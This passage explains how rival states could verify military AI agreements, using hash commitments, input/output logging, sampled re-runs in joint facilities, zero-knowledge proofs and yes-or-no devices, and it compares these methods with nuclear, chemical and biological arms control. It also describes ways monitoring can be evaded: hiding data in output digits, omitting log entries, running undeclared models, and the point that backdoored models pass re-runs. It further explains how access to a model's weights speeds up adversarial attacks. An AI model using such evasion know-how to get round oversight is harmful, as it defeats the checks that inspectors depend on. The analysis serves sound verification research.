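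Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that keeping the weights secret gives little protection. Attackers can query a closed commercial model and use its answers to recover some of its training data or to train an imitation. The military version may be on a classified network, but almost anyone can use the commercial model it came from. They are right that attackers can study a closed model, but the choice between open and closed models still affects security. An imitation is not an exact copy, and a company can limit or block suspicious queries, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

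Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that militaries may need to keep their AI separate from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. They are particularly concerned about intelligence and targeting, because commercial training data often contain personal information about civilians. An army that trained its own model could inspect the data and the weights without a supplier's consent. Training one is realistic for a vehicle classifier, which can be fairly small and needs mostly military images. A general language model would be far more expensive to train, and the army's engineers still could not fully explain it.

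## Inspection of military models between rival states

A defence ministry can secure the right to inspect a supplier's model by contract, but rival states have no such contract with each other. A state that lets a rival's inspectors examine its targeting model may be handing over the model itself. In June 2026 Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argued that AI researchers should help find a way to carry out such inspections despite these obstacles.

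Under current AI commitments, states mostly check their own compliance. Fujimoto and Benz want several parties to do the checking, under agreements on which components of a military system (weights, code, training data and logs) inspectors may examine and how to protect the secrets in them. They also propose monitoring the computing power that armed forces use for AI, much as inspectors already monitor nuclear material. Their proposals are a research agenda rather than a draft treaty. They consider human oversight critical until states agree on how to define the capabilities a treaty would prohibit.

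Which parts of a military AI system inspectors need to examine depends on the rule they are checking. To verify that a human approves every strike, they might need only the logs and the code that controls weapons release. They would need the training data to check a rule about how a model is trained, and some way to run its weights to check a rule about how it behaves. States will want to disclose as little as possible, so whether they accept an inspection depends largely on the rule.

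Such an arrangement could also help rivals after an accident. If one state's AI system fires by mistake, the other may take it for a deliberate attack. Fujimoto and Benz point out that a failure nobody can explain makes it much harder to restore trust. Records fixed in advance would at least let the state that fired show which model was running and what input it had received.

### Inspecting drones and data centres

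Inspectors don't need to examine a model's weights if a treaty only limits what AI may control. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper from the Washington research centre CSET, proposes such an inspection for military drones. A drone has separate subsystems for functions such as navigation, fuel, communications and weapons release. Inspectors would open only the subsystems relevant to the rule, called *verification zones*. The others would stay closed as *quarantine zones*, and inspectors would have to assume that these contain AI.

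To check that a drone cannot fire without a human decision, inspectors trace where the weapons-release subsystem's commands come from. The drone passes if commands can come only from a human operator, through software that the inspectors can read. It fails if any command can come from a quarantine zone, because an AI might be sending it. Designers could also add a checkpoint, a short program that lets a navigation AI send coordinates to the weapon but blocks any command to fire. Inspectors would then have to understand a small amount of ordinary code instead of a neural model.

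This is probably the most practical proposal for a single weapon, but it verifies only who sends the command. An operator who approves a machine's recommendation after 20 seconds, as an officer described doing with Lavender, would satisfy the rule. Mittelsteadt also concedes that current systems may be too interconnected to divide this way, in which case manufacturers would have to redesign them.

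He suggests looking for specialised AI chips as a quick first check. If the weapons subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, an AI probably does not control it. But ordinary processors can run small models, which may be enough for a small drone, and many phone and laptop processors now include AI circuits.

The owner can change a drone's software as soon as the inspectors leave. To detect changes, inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and check it at the next visit. They could also fit the drone with a sensor that picks up its electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the code it runs. According to Mittelsteadt, research funded by DARPA used this method to detect malware more than 99 per cent of the time. But jamming equipment, power lines and ageing circuits also affect the emissions. An army is also unlikely to let a rival's sensor fly on its drones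 in wartime.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assessed a much wider range of agreements. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that states will use AI for their most secret work. They concluded that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after one to three years of intense effort, or in about a year at a few key sites. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

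Data centres are easier to inspect than drones because they stay in one place and have a limited number of cables. Inspecting drones is also riskier for their owner, since almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. A state could prove that a weapon's onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy, but Harack and colleagues note that a more powerful computer elsewhere could still send the command to fire. A limit on onboard computing power would at least make the weapon depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

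Some of the most important military models, including those that rank targets or draft plans, can run in data centres, so Harack and colleagues' more optimistic finding could apply to them. However, Harack and colleagues warn that the methods available soonest suit civilian AI better than military AI, because armed forces have more to hide.

### Checking a model without taking it away

For data centres, Harack and colleagues describe a way for one state (the host) to prove to another (the inspector) which model it ran, without revealing the weights. The host first commits to a particular set of weights by giving the inspector a hash of the file, a short string computed with a *cryptographic hash function*. In Mittelsteadt's example, the widely used function SHA-256 turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a string of 64 characters. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings, and nobody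 knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash or to find another text with the same hash.

Before using a model, the host hashes the weights, code and settings and gives the hash to the inspector. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it prevents the host from later passing off other weights as the originals. The host should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the host used an unmodified open-weight model, the inspector could identify it by hashing the public files. The two sides also have to agree on a file format, because saving the same weights with fewer decimal places changes the hash.

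While the model is in service, the host logs every input and output, along with any random settings that affected a language model's choice of words. It sends the inspector a hash of the log each day. The hash doesn't let the inspector read the log, but if the host later altered the log, its hash would change.

The host could still leave some outputs out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this with a tap on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. A separate device removes hidden channels, such as messages encoded in the timing of signals. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers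 for a few months. Even if the system works, it will not detect a model running at a site the inspector does not know about.

The two sides next choose which log entries to check. A host that could predict the choice would make only those entries look right, while an inspector with a free choice could pick whatever its intelligence service most wanted to know. A coin-flip protocol avoids both problems. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other its hash, then both reveal their numbers and add them up. For a log with 100,000 entries, numbered from 0 to 99,999, the numbers 71,204 and 55,310 give 126,514, and dropping the leading 1 selects entry 26,514. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's. (Each must again add random characters before hashing, or its opponent could find the number by hashing all 100,000 possibilities.)

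The host then encrypts the weights and the selected entries and sends them to a facility that both states built and guard together, perhaps in a neutral country. Computers there check the hashes, run the committed model on the selected inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones. They release the result of the comparison and delete the rest.

Outputs may still differ slightly even when the host is honest, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. For example, with four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. States would have to agree on a tolerance or build systems that reproduce results exactly, which Harack and colleagues think is possible with effort. They also warn that a host could smuggle out data in the last digits of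 its outputs, where an inspector expects only noise.

It is not yet clear whether anyone can build a facility secure enough for such inspections. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data centre is believed able to withstand serious attacks by a state skilled in cyber operations. Detailed measurements of a chip's power use can reveal data even when the hardware is designed to keep it confidential.

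Similar checks could cover training. The host saves the weights at regular intervals. The facility starts from one saved version, repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that this can verify practically all properties of a training run, including its data. It also proposes that individual chips occasionally record hashes of the weights they hold, and estimates that this is feasible within one to five years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a more cautious assessment, because these methods rely partly on rules of thumb that a new kind of attack might defeat.

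### Zero-knowledge proofs and yes-or-no devices

A *zero-knowledge proof* could make the joint facility unnecessary. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that the committed weights produce a particular output from a particular input.

Such proofs can use a kind of commitment that permits arithmetic on hidden numbers. To commit to a weight *w*, the host raises an agreed number *g* to the power *w*, divides the result by an agreed prime number and publishes the remainder, *C*. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the commitments to two weights, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are known inputs, then

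*C*₁^*x*₁ × *C*₂^*x*₂ = *g*^(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)

where both sides stand for remainders after division by the prime. The exponent on the right is the weighted sum that a unit in a neural model computes, so an inspector who knows only the commitments can check whether the host has reported this sum correctly.

For example, let *g* be 2, the prime 101 and the secret weights 3 and 2. The commitments are then 8 and 4. For the inputs 2 and 1, the host reports a weighted sum of 8. The inspector calculates 8² × 4 = 256, which leaves a remainder of 54 when divided by 101. Since 2⁸ is also 256, the report is correct. A false report of 7 would fail, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 27.

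Anyone could guess weights this small, so a real system would use far larger numbers and mix in random ones. It would also have to hide the sums, because the sum for the inputs 1 and 0 is the first weight. Producing such a proof for every step of a large model takes far more computing than running the model. Harack and colleagues recommend further research on zero-knowledge proofs, because a major advance could give states many more options for verification.

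A simpler option is a device that examines something secret and releases only a yes or no. Inspectors used a related idea to verify compliance with the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors could use radiation detectors to distinguish the two by the neutrons from their warheads, without taking a missile apart.

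The host could load a military model's weights into a sealed computer, and the inspector could load tests kept secret from the host. The computer would show only whether the model passed, so the inspector would not see the weights and the host could not train the model for the tests.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a weakness if the inspector is allowed enough questions. Suppose a recogniser detects tanks from directly above but fails beyond some camera angle between 0 and 90 degrees. An inspector could find that angle to the nearest degree with seven questions by halving the range each time. The device should therefore give a single answer for a set of tests that both sides have agreed on in outline.

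Each side also has reason to distrust the device. The inspector may fear that it always shows "yes", and the host may fear that it contains a hidden transmitter. Checking the full structure of an advanced chip destroys it, so Harack and colleagues suggest simpler devices that the two states could make together with older technology. The states could build ten, choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart to check them. If one had been rigged, there would be a 10 per cent chance that it was the one in use.

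### What 300 re-runs can prove

Inspectors can check whether a host has been using another model by re-running a random sample of the logged outputs. If a share *q* of the logged outputs came from a different model, the chance that *n* random re-runs will miss all of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If that share is 1 per cent, 300 re-runs have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the substitution, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

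| Share of outputs from another model | Chance that 300 re-runs expose it | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The number of re-runs needed hardly depends on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample. The same 300 re-runs would be enough for 100,000 outputs or 100 million, which makes the method practical for a system in constant use.

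These figures assume that a re-run always reveals an output from another model, but two vehicle classifiers may both output "tank" for most pictures of tanks. If the two models agree 80 per cent of the time and 1 per cent of the logged outputs come from the substitute, re-runs would show a mismatch in only 0.2 per cent of the log. The chance that 300 re-runs will find a mismatch falls to 45 per cent, and about 1,500 are needed for a 95 per cent chance. Logging the models' exact scores instead of their labels would mostly solve this, because two different models rarely give the same score to several decimal places.

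A tolerance that is too strict causes false alarms. If rounding makes one honestly reported output in 1,000 fail the comparison, 300 re-runs have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false mismatch. A false accusation between nuclear powers could do more harm than a minor violation, so a treaty would need an agreed follow-up, such as repeating the calculation on the type of chip the host originally used.

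Random re-runs are also poor at catching rare violations. If a state used a forbidden model for 20 outputs out of a million, 300 random re-runs would miss the violation 99.4 per cent of the time. If those 20 were among 2,000 outputs that led to strikes, 300 re-runs from that group would expose the violation 96 per cent of the time. But the host would have to mark the outputs that led to strikes, which would reveal to the inspector how many there had been.

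When all the re-runs match, the inspectors have good evidence of which model produced the logged outputs, but not of whether it is safe, accurate or lawful to use. The tank classifier that relied on the ground would pass, because it would make the same mistakes in the facility as in service. A model with a backdoor would also pass. Nor do matching outputs show that the inputs were genuine, since a host could record a model's responses to old drone footage and present them as current operations.

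The re-runs are still useful when combined with other tests. If both states have tested and accepted a model, later re-runs can show that the host has not replaced it since the demonstration. Agreeing on the tests is harder. Fujimoto and Benz write that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation, and interpretability research is too immature to provide one.

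### The cost of disclosing weights

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, so an inspector who copies them acquires the model itself, whereas an inspector can measure a missile without acquiring it. A rival that obtained a vehicle recogniser's weights could install the model on its own drones without repeating the years of flights and labelling that produced the training images. The host could not find out how many copies existed.

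The weights also help an enemy find inputs that defeat the model. An enemy who read the tank classifier's formula, for example, would see at once that parking tanks on tarmac defeats the classifier.

Weaknesses in real models are not so easy to see, but an enemy with the weights can search for them much faster. The search typically uses the same gradient as a saliency map. Without the weights, the most direct way to estimate the gradient is to change one pixel at a time, which takes about a million queries for a one-megapixel image. With the weights, a computer can find the whole gradient in a single calculation that takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once. The enemy can then test camouflage in private, as with an open-weight model, and save the best pattern for a war.

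An army could retrain its model after every inspection to defend against attacks that exploit what the inspectors learned, since RAND found that such attacks are specific to each model. But the inspectors' conclusions about the old model's behaviour might not apply to the retrained one.

The other components can be just as sensitive. Training images show what a state's sensors can see and which enemy equipment it has photographed, while logs show where its forces operated and what they were looking for. Delaying inspection makes logs less sensitive, because a drone's position two years ago is seldom of much use to a rival. Harack and colleagues suggest that even checks made years later might deter some misuse of AI weapons. Delay protects weights less if newer models share the weaknesses of older ones.

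The information that proves a state's compliance can also make that state easier to attack. Arms control scholars call this the *transparency-security trade-off*. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

Rivals are very unlikely to exchange copies of their models' weights. They might accept sharing a hash of the weights, which reveals almost nothing about them, or letting inspectors read a short program that controls weapons release. Running the models in a joint facility is less risky than exchanging copies but riskier than the other two options, because a single security failure there would expose everything the procedure was meant to protect.

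### Nuclear, chemical and biological precedents

States have accepted intrusive inspections in nuclear arms control, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews. States without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it, and international inspectors check these declarations on site. To find undeclared facilities, the inspectors depend largely on tips from national intelligence agencies. The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other the number, type and location of the weapons that their treaties limited, and sent inspectors to check.

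Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of each type of system. This is encouraging, but undetected violations would not appear in the record, and there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier and weaker versions did fail. Inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret programme, which came close to building a nuclear weapon before governments gave the inspectors more power.

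Like the inspections in Iraq, hashes and re-runs of AI models start from what a state declares. They can show that a declared data centre ran a declared model, but not that the state has no other model elsewhere. Model weights also lack the rarity and radioactivity that make uranium and plutonium unusually easy to track.

The two superpowers were willing to disclose the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which shows that governments will give up important secrets when they fear an unlimited arms race more than disclosure. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. However, his conclusion concerns the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips and does not apply to a small recognition model on a missile.

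The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that such agreements take a long time to reach and carry out. Harack and colleagues note that states did not agree to it until they had spent decades solving the problem of verification. Mittelsteadt reports that the United States was still working to complete its disarmament in 2021, 24 years after joining. Chemical inspectors also have a partial equivalent of the yes-or-no device. They can set their analytical equipment to compare a sample only with a library of relevant substances, so that it does not display a factory's other chemicals.

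The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification regime. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Fujimoto and Benz say the convention lacks verification because many governments and companies are involved, research skills are spread worldwide, and most of the technology has both peaceful and military uses. Effective inspections would also have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. All of these problems apply to AI, and Fujimoto and Benz expect verification to be even harder there because software is intangible and changes quickly.

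The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states will sometimes sign an agreement they cannot verify. But according to Harack and colleagues, the great powers accepted it partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security. The United States and Britain considered biological weapons less useful than chemical ones, and both also had nuclear weapons. Few governments now think they could easily do without military AI, so states would probably demand better evidence of compliance than they did in 1972.

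### Whether a treaty can limit software

Critics argue that arms control works by counting things and that software cannot be counted. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and inspectors could count them at bases. A limit of 1,550 copies of a targeting model would be meaningless, because anyone with one copy can make another in seconds. A state would also have to prove that it has no secret copies, which is much harder than showing that a copy exists.

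A limit on what the software may do has a similar weakness, because an army can install a different version overnight. The same drone could require human approval during an inspection and fire by itself a week later. Critics of arms control in general argue that revealing military weaknesses can itself cause instability, and that treaties do not remove the conflicts of interest behind an arms race. Even New START, which covered weapons that inspectors could count, expired in February 2026.

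Supporters reply that inspectors can count the hardware instead. Advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Fujimoto and Benz want to monitor computing power because it can be measured, and they suggest that limits on military use alone would be less contentious than limits on all AI. Harack and colleagues add that the more of a state's known computing power inspectors can account for, the less is left for secret work.

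Limits on computing power work much better for large models than for small ones. If a state has 100,000 advanced chips and inspectors can account for 97,000, the other 3,000 would need almost two years to train a prohibited language model that takes two million chip-days. If a vehicle recogniser takes 100 chip-days, the same 3,000 chips could train it in 48 minutes. A limit could therefore restrict a large model that plans campaigns, but it would hardly affect a classifier that scores people as possible targets.

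Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is more closely related to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally, which could answer this objection. They call for research to test the hypothesis but do not yet present evidence for it. The reported case of Lavender is evidence against it, since a classifier of that kind probably needed little computing power compared with a language model.

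Supporters also argue that verification does not have to be perfect. Mittelsteadt cites the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought it was enough to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Even a check with a 45 per cent chance of exposing a violation would still be worth having, because the risk of being caught can discourage cheating.

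Nitze's standard is harder to meet for software than for missiles because a software violation can become dangerous sooner. Building a secret missile force takes years, so an annual inspection can catch it in time. Loading autonomous software onto 10,000 existing drones might take a few days. Physical restrictions would give more warning. If a drone has no wiring between its computer and its weapons release, its owner would have to rebuild it before software could release the weapons, and inspectors might notice work on thousands of drones.

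The supporters' best historical argument is that strong inspection systems grew out of weak ones. Baker notes that nuclear inspections began with research reactors and later expanded to all of a state's nuclear facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union tried out inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones. AI inspections could likewise begin with data centres that do no secret work, where a mistake would do less harm. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because the nuclear powers had decades to improve their methods, while AI developers release new models every few months.

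Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that it may be too early for binding AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits. For example, two rivals could exchange hashes of the models in their missile defence systems and promise to reveal the matching logs to a neutral panel after an accident. Either state could still cheat by running an undeclared model, but neither would have to disclose its weights in peacetime, and a state that had fired by mistake could offer some evidence besides its word.
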